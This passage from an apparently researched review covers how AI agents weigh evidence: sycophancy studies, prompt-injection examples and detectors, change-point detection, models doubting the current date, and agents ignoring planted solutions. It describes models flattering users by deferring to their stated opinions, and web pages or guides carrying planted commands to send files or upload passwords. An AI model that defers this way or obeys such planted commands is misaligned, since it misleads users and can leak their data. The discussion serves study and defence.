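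A misleading finding should have some lasting effect, because it is still evidence after later findings outweigh it, but it should rarely change the answer. If the genuine findings favour the right diagnosis over the wrong one by 1,000 to 1, a misleading finding with a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of the wrong one cuts the odds to 100 to 1, and the right diagnosis is still 99% likely. A doctor would then have more reason to suspect a mix-up at the laboratory than to change the diagnosis.

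### Pressure from the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. It is hard to measure because a user's opinion can also be evidence, so a model that moves towards it may be updating correctly. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separate sycophancy from correct updating by varying who holds the opinion. They asked models how likely it was that a conversation would end in a certain way, or that an action was moral or culturally acceptable. One version of the prompt included no opinion, another attributed belief in the outcome to a named third person, and another attributed it to the user with the words "I believe".

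The shift in the model's odds when it is given a third person's opinion, rather than none, shows how much weight it gives to somebody's view. Any further shift when the opinion is the user's own is a sign of deference. The table gives each average shift in log odds as the number by which it multiplies the odds.

| Model | Effect of a third person's opinion | Further effect if the opinion is the user's |
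|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | × 1.09 | × 1.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | × 1.38 | × 1.08 |
| Phi-4 14B | × 1.20 | × 1.22 |
| Mistral 7B | × 1.30 | × 1.42 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | × 0.92 | × 1.87 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | × 0.96 | × 3.20 |

Comparing only "no opinion" with "I believe" would make GPT-4o mini's whole shift look like sycophancy, although most of it appeared no matter who held the opinion. In the two Llama models, deference accounts for the entire shift.

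The separation isn't perfect. Atwell and colleagues note that quoting only one person's view may hint that the user shares it, so the first step may include some deference. A user can also deserve more weight than a stranger, though that was hardly the case in these tasks. Someone who works on a codebase every day, for example, often knows things about it that the agent can't see.

Deference can improve a model's answers by accident. Atwell and colleagues compared each answer with the posterior implied by the model's own prior and likelihoods. When a model had updated too little, pressure from the user usually pushed it closer to that posterior, and when it had updated too much, pressure pushed it further away. This follows almost by definition, but it means that a test that scores only final answers can reward a model for giving in.

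Training a model to defer less to the user can also make it defer more to other people. After the researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent answers, the extra effect of the user's opinion fell from × 3.20 to × 1.13, but the effect of a third person's opinion rose from × 0.96 to × 1.93.

Criticism of an answer works in much the same way. Suppose a model is 90% sure of an answer and the user asks, "Are you sure?" If users ask this after 60% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, the question doubles the odds of a mistake, raising its probability from 10% to 18%. The model should check its work and keep its answer if it finds nothing wrong. Repeating the question adds little evidence, since a user who doubted the answer once will probably keep doubting it. A specific objection, such as "line 3 divides by zero", can be much stronger evidence because the model can check line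 3.

Atwell and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Laban and colleagues in which models performed worse after users challenged their answers. If the models had changed only the answers that a second look showed to be wrong, their performance would have improved.

### Evidence and instructions

Text that an agent retrieves can contain commands as well as claims. A web page might include a claim that a library is out of date and a command for any AI agent reading the page to send a file somewhere. The claim is evidence about the library, but whether the agent should obey the command depends on whether the person who wrote it has the authority to instruct the agent.

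Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Claude should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information, not as commands. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, for example, Claude should take into account that the email contains them, but be guided by what the user and the developer want.

A command on a page can be strong evidence that someone has tampered with the page. Suppose one in a thousand untampered pages contains a command for AI agents to disregard their users, and half of tampered pages do. If a page has a 5% prior chance of tampering, finding such a command raises that chance to 96%. The agent should then ignore the command and stop relying on the page for any claim that an attacker might want the agent to believe.

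Most instructions in documents are harmless, however. A project's setup guide may include an instruction to install the dependencies first, which is good evidence about how the project works. If the user has asked the agent to set up the project, the agent should usually follow the guide, because that is part of what the user asked for. The user's request doesn't cover an instruction in the same guide to upload the user's passwords.

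Users have authority over the task, but this doesn't make their factual claims true. If a user tells a coding agent to use `applymap` on a machine with pandas 3.0.0, the agent can do so, but it should add that the code will fail.

### Warnings and the cost of suspicion

One possible defence is a detector, a second model that warns the agent about suspicious text. The value of a warning depends on how well the detector separates planted text from honest text, so one that flags everything provides no information. Suppose 50 documents in 1,000 are planted, and a detector flags 90% of those and 10% of the honest ones. It flags 45 planted documents and 95 honest ones, so a flagged document has a 32% chance of being planted. By the rule used for the emails, the highest likelihood ratio a document can have falls from 20 to about 3 if it is flagged and rises to about 170 if it isn't. A good detector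 therefore also gives the agent more reason to trust unflagged documents.

Wan and colleagues' defence may be close to that last case. An "analyst" model reads each piece of evidence and writes a warning about the intent behind it, which the software places in front of the evidence. With GPT-4.1 as the analyst, GPT-5's average rating of the subtle falsehoods fell from 3.91 to 2.81. It fell only to 3.37 with GPT-5 as the analyst, and to 3.51 with the open model Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-4.1 had also written the fake evidence, which may have made the evidence easier for it to recognise.

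The analyst's instructions were to issue a warning if the evidence implied that the claim was true, which honest evidence for a true claim also does. Since the researchers tested only false claims, we can't tell from the results whether the warnings help a model distinguish true claims from false ones or just make it doubt everything. Some of the benefit may also come from ordinary fact-checking. One published warning included the fact that no credible historian supported the claim, which has little to do with intent.

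Hu and colleagues did include true claims. Their monitor separates posts that would establish a claim if accurate from posts that only make it plausible, and it raises an alarm when the posts in a feed promote a claim that none of them would establish alone. It found direct support in 39% of the feeds for true claims and 6% of the feeds for rumours. Finding direct support therefore multiplies the odds that a claim is true by about 6, but finding none multiplies them by only 0.65, which is weak grounds for rejecting a claim. The monitor doesn't combine posts, so it finds no direct support for the many true conclusions that follow only from several posts together.

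The alarm, together with a new option to answer "uncertain", raised the accuracy of four open models by 6 to 29 percentage points. But the test contained 158 rumours and 80 true claims, and "uncertain" counted as correct for a rumour, so a model that accepted no claims would have scored 66%. With the monitor, the four models scored 68% to 77% on feeds with fictional names, and each did worse on feeds with real names.

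An agent that doubts everything may dismiss real news as fabricated or keep asking for evidence it already has. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the second problem in the diagnosis study. It did not commit to a diagnosis in 60% of cases, although each record contained enough evidence for one, and its accuracy was only 34%.

Feng and colleagues got better results by making the model check specific things before committing to a diagnosis. Their software retrieves notes from other published cases on how to tell similar diseases apart. In a separate call, the model then has to explain which findings favour the proposed diagnosis over its rivals, and the software confirms that each quoted finding appears in the patient's record. With these checks, Claude Opus 4.8 left 8% of cases unanswered and its accuracy rose to 85%. Across five models, a strong misleading finding led to the wrong diagnosis it pointed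 to in 6–16% of cases, down from 27–66%. The software can't verify that a finding in the record is genuine, so a planted finding would pass the quotation check. But it does make it harder for one striking finding to settle the diagnosis before the model has compared it with the others.

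## Telling a changed environment from noise

Accurate evidence can mislead an agent if it is out of date. The lookup tool from the earlier examples, which normally succeeds 95% of the time, may work all morning and then start to fail because somebody moved the database. The move is a change point, and the successes before it are a poor guide to whether later calls will work.

In the earlier example, the tool might have been broken from the start. Here the agent has its own record of the tool working and must decide when to stop relying on that record. One failure isn't enough to show that the tool has changed, since a working tool still fails once in 20 calls. An agent that treats every failure as a change will keep discarding good evidence, but waiting for proof would mean repeatedly calling a broken tool.

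*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Yao Xie, 2026) gives the standard statistical form of the problem. A program computes a score after each observation and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but makes the program slower to detect a real change.

### Keeping a running score

The statistician E. S. Page published the best-known method, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), in 1954. It compares two hypotheses, for example that the tool still succeeds 95% of the time and that its success rate has dropped to 50%. After each call, the agent adds the log likelihood ratio to a running score:

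failure: log(0.50 / 0.05) ≈ +2.30
success: log(0.50 / 0.95) ≈ −0.64

The agent resets the score to zero whenever it would fall below zero, so that old successes can't hide a later change. Without this rule, a hundred early successes would take the score to −64, and the tool would then have to fail about 30 times in a row to set off an alarm at 4.

| Call | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0 |
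| 2 | failure | 2.30 |
| 3 | success | 1.66 |
| 4 | success | 1.02 |
| 5 | failure | 3.32 |
| 6 | failure | 5.62 (alarm) |

If the alarm is set at 4, two failures in a row always trigger it, because they add 4.61 to the score. A score of 4 means that the recent results are about 55 times more probable if the tool has changed than if it hasn't (e⁴ ≈ 55). If the tool hasn't changed, the likelihood ratio for a change at any particular call has at most a 1 in 55 chance of ever reaching 55. A change could start at any call, and each new call adds another chance of a false alarm, so false alarms come on average at most once in about 55 calls.

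This limit holds for any pair of hypotheses and is often pessimistic. For this tool, the exact average is about 340 calls between false alarms. After a real drop to 50%, the alarm takes about 5 calls on average to go off. With a threshold of 2, it would go off at the first failure. That would take only 2 calls on average after the drop, but it would also happen once in 20 calls when the tool is fine. A threshold of 6 would guarantee an average of about 400 calls between false alarms, but the alarm would need at least three failures to go off.

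CUSUM works best for the change it was designed to find. If the tool's success rate drops to 80% instead of 50%, the same alarm takes about 22 calls to go off, because the successes cancel most of what the failures add. An agent that needs to detect small drops should use 80% as its second hypothesis, though it will need more calls to tell 80% from 95%.

The calculation also treats failures as independent. If a working tool that has just failed has a 50% chance of failing again, as in the earlier example, false alarms occur about once every 40 calls instead of once every 340. Xie points out that for language models, each observation often depends on earlier ones, so the program should look for a change in that dependence.

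### Estimating when the last change happened

CUSUM produces an alarm, but an agent also needs to know how much of its old evidence to keep. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) calculates this by tracking the run length, which is the number of observations since the last change, and giving a probability to every possible value.

Each run length has its own prediction, based only on the observations since that run began. When a new result arrives, the method multiplies each run length's probability by how well it predicted the result. It then moves a small share of the probability to a run length of zero, in case a change comes before the next observation. This share, called the hazard rate, is the assumed rate of change. Every other run length grows by one. The overall prediction is the average of the separate predictions, weighted by the run lengths' probabilities.

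Suppose the tool has succeeded 20 times in a row, and the agent is sure that nothing changed during those calls. It expects a change about once in 100 calls, and has no idea how reliable the tool would be afterwards, so it treats all success rates as equally likely. Then the tool fails. After 20 successes, the old run gives a failure a probability of 1/22, while a new run gives it 1/2:

old run: 0.99 × 1/22 = 0.045
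new run: 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005

There is now a 10% chance that the tool had already changed. If we allow another 1% for a change before the next call, there is an 89% chance that the old conditions will still hold. The table shows the rest of the calculation alongside ordinary updating, which counts all the calls equally.

| Failures after 20 successes | Probability that the old conditions hold | Expected success rate, change-point method | Expected success rate, ordinary updating |
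|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 89% | 85% | 91% |
| 2 | 52% | 58% | 88% |
| 3 | 15% | 30% | 84% |

After three failures, the 20 successes have lost most of their influence on the prediction, but the agent hasn't deleted them. If the fourth call succeeds, the probability that the old conditions hold rises from 15% to 41%, and the old successes regain some of their influence.

How quickly an agent should conclude that its environment has changed depends heavily on how often it expects changes. If it expected one only every 1,000 calls, the old conditions would still be 65% likely to hold after three failures. If it expected one every 10 calls, a single failure would cut that probability to about 40%. Adams and MacKay assumed an average of 250 readings between changes for measurements from a well, 250 trading days for share prices, and 1,000 weeks for British coal-mining disasters.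 In the well data, the estimated number of readings since the last change fell to zero where the readings jumped, and the method's predictions became less certain just afterwards. An agent rarely has a good estimate of the rate of change for the systems it works with, but it should assume a higher rate for a shared database during a migration than for a library installed on a machine nobody else uses.

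A change in the environment can be a reason for an agent to trust the session less and its training more, because older observations then carry less weight. Suppose someone upgrades pandas from version 2 to version 3 in the middle of a session. The agent has seen `applymap` work several times that day, but only in the old version. It should now give those observations less weight than what it learned about version 3 in training.

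The method assumes that conditions before a change provide no information about conditions after it. That assumption is too strict for most software, since an upgrade that renames one function leaves hundreds of others unchanged. An agent that detects a pandas upgrade should question its beliefs about pandas, but it has no reason to forget where the user keeps the data files.

### Forgetting at a steady rate

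A simpler approach is to give all evidence less weight as it ages. With a discount factor of 0.9, the latest observation has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on. These weights add up to 10, so the agent in effect remembers about 10 observations, whether or not the environment has changed.

This makes the estimate less accurate whether or not the tool changes. While the tool keeps working normally, the estimate of its success rate still varies by about 5 percentage points, even after a thousand calls. An agent that counted all thousand equally would typically be within about 0.7 points. When the tool does change, the old results lose weight too slowly. They still make up nearly half of the total weight after 7 calls and 12% after 20. In the example with 20 successes and three failures, the agent that discounts old results would put the success rate at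 about 70%, compared with 30% for the change-point method.

A higher discount factor makes the agent's estimates fluctuate less but slows its adaptation to change. At 0.99, the agent effectively averages over about 100 observations, and a result loses half its weight after 69 more calls. No single factor is right for a tool that stays the same for weeks and then suddenly breaks.

Steady forgetting makes more sense when conditions drift constantly and without warning. *ParetoBandit* (2026) describes a program that chooses which language model handles each request. Providers sometimes update their models without notice, so old results gradually become less relevant. The program forgets by multiplying its stored totals by a fixed number, which takes almost no computation. Adams and MacKay's method must track one more run length after every observation, although they suggest dropping the very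 unlikely ones.

### Transformers trained on changing sequences

Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, studied sequences in which a linear rule with random noise turns inputs into outputs, and a different linear rule replaces it once, at an unknown moment. They proved that a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, can come as close as desired to the best possible predictions for such a sequence.

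The proof describes a network that keeps running totals of the data and subtracts earlier totals from the latest one to get the data since each possible change point. It then calculates how well each change point explains those data, makes a prediction for each, and averages the predictions, weighted by the probability of each change point. This is close to Adams and MacKay's method. The network needs more attention heads when there are more possible change points, but only one for the subtraction step if it is given the time of the change.

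A proof that such a network exists doesn't show that training will produce one, so Dudley and colleagues also trained small transformers like GPT-2 on artificial sequences of 30 observations. The change came somewhere between the 10th and 20th observation in training and at the 12th in the test. Averaged over 5,000 test sequences, the transformers' error closely followed that of the optimal method. The same was true in a harder test, in which each state of a system depended on the one before.

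Some of the transformers were given information about the timing of the change. Those without it made errors right after the change that were almost ten times as large as the error of a predictor with no data, and they needed several more observations to recover. A transformer that was told of the change just after it happened made one such error and then immediately did as well as one that was told in advance. Being told in advance also improved predictions before the change, because the other transformers were already adjusting theirs to allow for a possible change.

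In one variant, the new rule was nearly the reverse of the old one, so the old data were still useful to anyone who knew the connection. The transformer kept using the old data, and it matched a method that used them to form a prior for the new rule.

The transformers had also learned from training when to expect a change. Every training sequence had exactly one, always in the middle third, so a surprising result there was likely to reflect a real change rather than noise. An agent using an unfamiliar company's database has no similar experience of how often it changes. The proof also covers only one change and linear rules. Dudley and colleagues did find that warnings helped with messier data. They gave an existing forecasting model the dates of policy changes in Thailand, without retraining it, and its errors on disease forecasts fell by about 25% when the forecast period included a change.

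Training on changing tasks doesn't always produce a model that adapts well. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a model of human behaviour whose training data included a task in which the better of two options switched several times. In a similar task with one switch, Centaur moved away from the old option only weakly on average, and in some runs not at all.

### How general models forget

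General language models have seen plenty of text about changing conditions, but few developers have trained them to estimate change points. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) tested how these models treat old evidence. It used three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, each with and without instruction tuning. The models saw 100 rolls of a die that favoured one face for the first 50 rolls and another for the last 50. In a second task, the average of a series of numbers dropped from 2 to −2 at the same point.

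The researchers fitted a discount factor to each model's predictions. The best fit was below 1 for every model and lower for the instruction-tuned versions, which means those versions forgot faster. The gap between a model's predictions and its best-fitting discounted filter was usually less than 13% of the total error. Gupta and colleagues' coin experiment had suggested the same kind of forgetting.

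However, the fit doesn't show that the models forget at a steady rate, because a factor below 1 will fit any model that adapts at all after the 51st roll better than perfect memory will. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their filter with a change-point method, which would also have adapted. In one model, the internal activity before and after the change fell into two almost perfectly separate groups. This could reflect an abrupt switch rather than gradual forgetting, but the rolls also changed at that point. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need long sequences without any change, where the estimates of a model that forgets at a steady rate would keep fluctuating and those of a change-point method would settle.

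Zhang and colleagues contradict themselves on what causes the forgetting. In the introduction, they write that the quality of a model's updates is unrelated to how much it attends to past evidence. Later they report a correlation of −0.85 between that attention and the size of the model's updating errors, and describe attention as a primary influence. The correlation comes from one model on one task, so the role of attention remains unclear.

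### Persistence, and failing to look again

Psychologists use the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task to test how people respond to a hidden rule change. The player matches each item to one of four cards by colour, shape or number of symbols, without knowing which counts. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had five models and 120 people play 64 rounds. The rule changed after eight correct answers in a row. The players knew that it could change, but not when.

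Four of the five models made more persistence errors, in which they kept using the old rule, than other errors. People showed the opposite pattern. But those four models also got more answers right than people did, and the fifth, DeepSeek-R1, did about as well as people, so the pattern of errors isn't clear evidence that the models updated too little.

A perfect player would also make mostly errors of persistence. The rule changes without warning, so the player's first answer after a change follows the old rule. The player then guesses between the two remaining rules and is wrong about half the time, which makes about two errors of persistence for each error of another kind. The models' pattern may therefore mean only that they made few random mistakes. Counting old-rule answers after the first "incorrect" would measure under-updating better.

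Card sorting is also easier than the problem with the lookup tool because the feedback contains no noise. Once the player knows the rule, a single "incorrect" proves that it has changed. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old.

Random rewards make it harder to know when to switch. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose 100 times between two planets that sometimes held gold. When both planets held gold 25% of the time, the models still settled on one. At the strictest setting, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, they chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in 90–97% of runs. When one planet held gold 75% of the time and the other 25%, they chose the better one in 95–98% of trials at that setting, so they rarely checked the other.

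This rigidity did the models little harm, because the payoffs never changed. With two equal planets, it makes no difference which one a model visits, and with unequal ones, sticking to the better planet is nearly the best strategy. The researchers leave changing payoffs to future work. If payoffs did change, occasional re-checks would matter, as they do for an abandoned tool. Visiting the worse planet once in every 20 trips would reduce finds of gold by only about 2.5 per 100 trips.

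The study attributes the rigidity to slow learning combined with almost no randomness in the choices. The slow learning is doubtful. In the fitted formula, a learning rate of 0.2 reduces the weight of older results by 20% with each new result, as a discount factor of 0.8 would. The fitted rates ran from 0.09 to 0.33, which corresponds to a memory of only about 3 to 11 results. The models may have got stuck mainly because they kept choosing whichever planet looked better and so got no new results from the other. They also had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

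### Noticing a change and working out what it was

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues tested change detection more directly in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025). Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, such as a simulation of growing plants. The player first explores a world freely to learn its rules. In the change-detection task, it then enters a version in which one rule changes partway through, and has to identify the first moment the change shows. An exact answer scores 1, a late answer gets partial credit, and a false alarm before the change scores 0.

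Claude Opus 4.6, the newest model tested, scored 39.9% overall and 19.8% on change detection, its lowest score among the three kinds of task. The best earlier model, o3, scored 27.5% overall. The human score was 90.2% overall, but this figure uses the 80th-percentile attempt on each problem, so it represents a good player rather than an average one. Each model had only one attempt per problem, and Opus 4.6 is no longer a frontier model.

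Misjudging noise is only one cause of the low scores. A player that hasn't learned the original rules can't tell a changed rule from one it never understood. To notice a change, the player also has to do something that the changed rule affects. In 2 of the 43 worlds, a program that acted at random never triggered the change within 1,000 steps.

People explored more like experimenters than the models did. About a quarter of their distinct actions were resetting the world or waiting to see what would happen, compared with less than 7% for each of the five original models. After a reset, people often repeated almost the same actions, which makes it easier to see the effect of a single change. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset the world in 31 of the 43 environments. In the related task of filling in hidden parts of a scene, models sometimes recognised that what they saw contradicted the rules they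 had learned, but still answered by those rules.

Recent tests with tools come closer to an agent's daily work. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), tools have meaningless names, fail at random and sometimes change their behaviour permanently, so an agent has to tell a temporary failure from a lasting change. The agents learned accurately what each tool did, but after a change they searched through the tools exhaustively, even when what they had learned pointed to the next step. In one sense they updated too much, because they gave up knowledge that was still useful.

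One observation after a change should often revise several beliefs together. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes a task in which the correct responses to several made-up words all switch without warning. After one error, a player that knows they switch together can update every response, while one that has memorised each word separately must relearn them one by one. For an agent, one missing field in a database record may be enough to suggest that the whole database has a new format.

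*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh and Shrivastava, 2026) studies agents that work through a computer's command line. Its software finds an assumption behind a successful solution, such as where a resource is located, and changes the environment so that the assumption no longer holds. The goal stays the same, and the task can still be solved. The agents did considerably worse on the changed tasks. They often saw evidence of the change but failed to work out its cause and revise their plan. An alarm like CUSUM's would not have been enough, since it can detect a change but not identify it.

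*AdaExploreBench* (2026) found similar limits in agents that had to decide for themselves when to explore and whether hidden rules had shifted, although its changes were simpler than most real ones. These results describe agents' default behavior, which training can improve. When Singh and Shrivastava trained agents on environments that had changed in this way, the agents did better both on changed tasks they hadn't seen before and on the original, unchanged tasks.

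## Checking whether an agent uses findings it did not expect

An agent may receive decisive information and still act as if it hadn't, either because it judged the information false or because it carried on with its plan without considering it. An agent that rejects true reports needs a better prior or better sources, but neither will help an agent that ignores what it reads.

### A model that didn't believe the date

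Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout*. The day before, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince the model that the year was 2025. It rejected one proof after another and suggested that he was deliberately misleading it, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. Its training data ran only through 2024, and it had no internet access at first. Once it could search the web, it accepted the date and apologised, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*.

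The previous model had the same problem. In the forum post *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user quotes reasoning in which the model attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty clock on the user's machine. When the user asked what day it was, the model apologised and then described April 3, 2025 as about a year in the future.

Access to search didn't fully stop Gemini 3 from doubting recent events. In February 2026, another user posted transcripts in which the model searched the web and mostly answered correctly, while its reasoning treated the results as satire, simulation or an alternate reality. For example, it correctly named the head of the US Department of War after doubting the news reports that gave the name. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that the model, when asked to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events, treated the text as fiction set in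 2025.

A model can mistake a real news report dated after its training cutoff for fiction or an error, because all the text in its training data that mentions such dates is forecasts, plans, fiction or mistakes. In actual use, most documents with such dates are genuine. Individual news items also look improbable because few people could have predicted them, although it was almost certain that some surprising things would happen. *RealFactBench* (2025) found that models were much worse at checking claims from after their cutoff, though either ignorance or disbelief could explain this.

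### A better prior about the date

Gemini 3 could have ruled out the year 2024 without any evidence from the session. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a model's knowledge can't extend past its release date, and Gemini 3's knowledge was already more than ten months old on the day it was released.

Suppose a model knows that its data end in December 2024. It assumes that developers take 3 to 15 months to release a model and that people then use it for a year, with every month in each range equally likely. (These figures are invented.) Its prior for the current year is then:

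| 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28% | 69% | 3% |

Suppose a user provides a screenshot of a news site from 2025. Some doubt is reasonable, because anyone can make a convincing fake with an image generator. If there is a 5% chance that a user would supply such a screenshot when the year isn't 2025, the likelihood ratio is 20. A model that initially puts the probability of 2025 at 0.1% ends at 2%, while one that starts at 28% ends at 89%. Both models use the same likelihood ratio, so the difference comes entirely from their priors.

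A search tool provides better evidence than a screenshot because the user doesn't control the results. But if the model suspects that the whole session is simulated, more searching won't help, since a real 2026 and a good simulation of 2026 would produce the same results. In one of the February transcripts, the model counted the date in its prompt as evidence that the session was simulated. The date would support that conclusion only if it appeared more often in simulations than in real sessions, and developers often include it in real sessions too. The doubt mostly wasted time here, because the right answer was the same either way. But an agent that mistakes a real system for a simulation may do harm.

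### Stating the year and reasoning from it

A model that has been told the date may state it correctly and still make some assumptions that don't fit it. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) compared the year that models state with the year that their grammar implies. They gave a model sentence openings with different years, such as "In 1960 there", and measured whether a past-tense verb was more likely to follow than a present or future one. They took the first year for which the past tense was less likely as the model's implied current year.

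In 13 models that had only been pretrained, the implied year differed from the year of the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. It was too early in eight models and too late in one. A model's estimate of its own cutoff may therefore be too early, perhaps because people keep writing about events for years after they happen.

The researchers then put a sentence giving the current year in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. They tried all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A small model they had fine-tuned with such prompts stated the given year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. The year its tenses implied was always between 2019 and 2030. Among the newer models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B did best. It always stated the given year, and its tenses matched that year 53% of the time.

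The two kinds of answer also seem to depend on different processes inside the model. When van Adrichem and colleagues replaced the model's internal representation of one year with that of another, the verb tense changed to match. They found no equally consistent mechanism for the stated year. Fine-tuning and direct edits to the weights also did not reliably shift both years together.

The researchers didn't test Gemini, many of the target years were far from the present, and completing a sentence is very different from an agent's usual work. Still, their result suggests how a model could read the correct date in its prompt and keep reasoning as if it were earlier. Asking "What year is it?" is therefore a weak test. A better test would include tasks that depend on the date, such as deciding whether a meeting has already happened.

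### Solutions that agents found and ignored

Unlike Gemini 3, which discussed the evidence it doubted, the agents studied in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* mostly passed over a useful finding without comment. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put complete task solutions where agents would come across them, a method they call solution injection. For SWE-Bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, two sets of programming and command-line tasks, they placed a file called `solution.sh` in the agent's working folder. For AppWorld, whose tasks involve everyday apps such as email and calendars, they added a command to the help text and described it as returning the complete solution.

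They counted a discovery when the file name or command appeared in the agent's context, and an interaction when the agent then tried to read or run the solution. Each agent attempted each task ten times. If *c* of *n* attempts included an interaction, the chance of at least one in *k* randomly chosen attempts is

interaction@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. With four interactions in ten attempts, interaction@1 is 40% and interaction@3 is 83%, so results for different values of *k* aren't comparable. The table gives the rates for a single attempt.

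| Model | Terminal-Bench: discovered / used | SWE-Bench: discovered / used | AppWorld: discovered / used |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81% / 37% | 98% / 17% | 98% / 0.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 79% / 50% | 53% / 6% | 100% / 0.3% |
| Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned on terminal tasks | 80% / 50% | 94% / 15% | 91% / 6% |

The discovery rates on AppWorld are less impressive than they look, because the prompt included an instruction to open the help text. The rates of use on Terminal-Bench were low even though the prompt there included an instruction to investigate every file the agent discovered before starting the task. The agents also missed many easy successes by ignoring the solutions. With solutions available, gpt-oss-120b's success rate rose by 11.4 percentage points on Terminal-Bench but by only 2.6 on AppWorld and 1.0 on SWE-Bench. All three models are open, and none was at the frontier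 by late 2026, so current agents may do better.

Engländer and colleagues call the missing trait environmental curiosity, but *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) would reserve the word "curiosity" for systems that choose actions to improve their predictions about the environment.

### What made agents more likely to look

Giving agents an extra tool for editing files made them less likely to use the solutions. In SWE-Bench, the rate at which gpt-oss-120b used them fell from 17% to 11% in one agent framework and from 16% to 8% in another, although its success rate rose in both. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with an editor start editing straight away instead of looking around first. This may not matter much for an agent that can already do the task.

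With more reasoning, gpt-oss-120b used more of the solutions it discovered on Terminal-Bench, rising from 18% at low effort to 46% at high effort. On AppWorld, it used almost none at any effort level. A prompt telling the agent to explore and investigate every file also raised use on Terminal-Bench, from 23% to 37%. The same prompt raised success on the original tasks, which had no planted solutions, from 40% to 44.5%.

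To test the effect of narrow training, the researchers fine-tuned Command A Reasoning either on varied terminal tasks or only on AppWorld tasks. The version trained on AppWorld solved more of the original AppWorld tasks on the first attempt (44% vs. 35%). But when solutions were available, it used one in at least one of ten attempts on only 27% of tasks, compared with 42% for the other version. It also solved slightly fewer of the original tasks when given ten attempts at each (62% vs. 64%). Three other training methods meant to make agents use unexpected findings didn't work.

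### Were the agents avoiding a cheat?

An agent might deliberately avoid a file called `solution.sh` because it looks like an answer key and developers discourage models from cheating on tests. To check for this, Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 classify the reasoning in runs where agents discovered a solution but didn't use it. GLM-4.7 found no case in which the agent suspected a trap. In 0.2% to 4.9% of these runs, depending on the model and benchmark, the agent stated a preference for its own approach. In nearly all the others, it either never mentioned the solution or mentioned it and moved on. In one AppWorld run, gpt-oss-120b listed "solution" among apps such as Gmail and Spotify, then looked for the user's phone contacts.

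The classification had no category for "this looks like cheating". Agents that said so would probably have been counted as preferring their own approach, so there can't have been many of them. But training could have taught agents to avoid answer keys without saying why they do.

Renaming the file provides better evidence. When the researchers called it `README.md`, a common name for a project's introduction, gpt-oss-120b still opened it in only 37.5% of Terminal-Bench runs. Opening a README doesn't look like cheating, so inattention is the more likely explanation. In another variant, a message asked the agent to consider whether anything it had observed was relevant, and use rose from 37% to 53%. The message gave no permission to copy a solution, though an agent could have taken it as a hint. When told to run the file, the agent did so in 95% of runs, but an agent worried about cheating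 would also have obeyed, so this result fits both explanations.

On AppWorld, where agents ignored the solutions most often, the researchers didn't try an innocent name for the command, so reluctance to cheat could explain more of the gap there. A reluctant agent could also have told the user about the solution and then done the work itself. The interaction measure would count that as a failure, though many users would prefer it. A test should therefore plant something that an agent can use without seeming to cheat.

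### Separating not seeing, not believing and not using

Suppose a company has moved its customer records, and a note in the agent's working folder gives the new server's address. A developer runs the agent 100 times with the note and 100 times without it. The developer checks the session log to see whether the note entered the context window. To find out whether the agent believes the note, the developer copies the session at that point, asks the copy where the records are, and then discards it so that the question can't affect the agent's next action. Finally, the developer checks which server the agent connects to.

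| Note in context? | Belief changed? | Action changed? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | not seen |
| yes | no | no | not believed |
| yes | yes | no | not used |
| yes | no | yes | followed without belief |
| yes | yes | yes | used |

Suppose the note enters the context in 80 of 100 runs, the copy gives the new address in 60 of those 80, and the agent connects to the new server in 30 of those 60. Then 20 failures come from not seeing the note, 20 from not believing it and 30 from not using it. If the agent also finds the new server in 5 of the runs without the note, the note accounts for about 25 of the 30 successes. Gemini 3's correct answers in February 2026 would belong in the fourth row, but a test that scored only answers would not show this.

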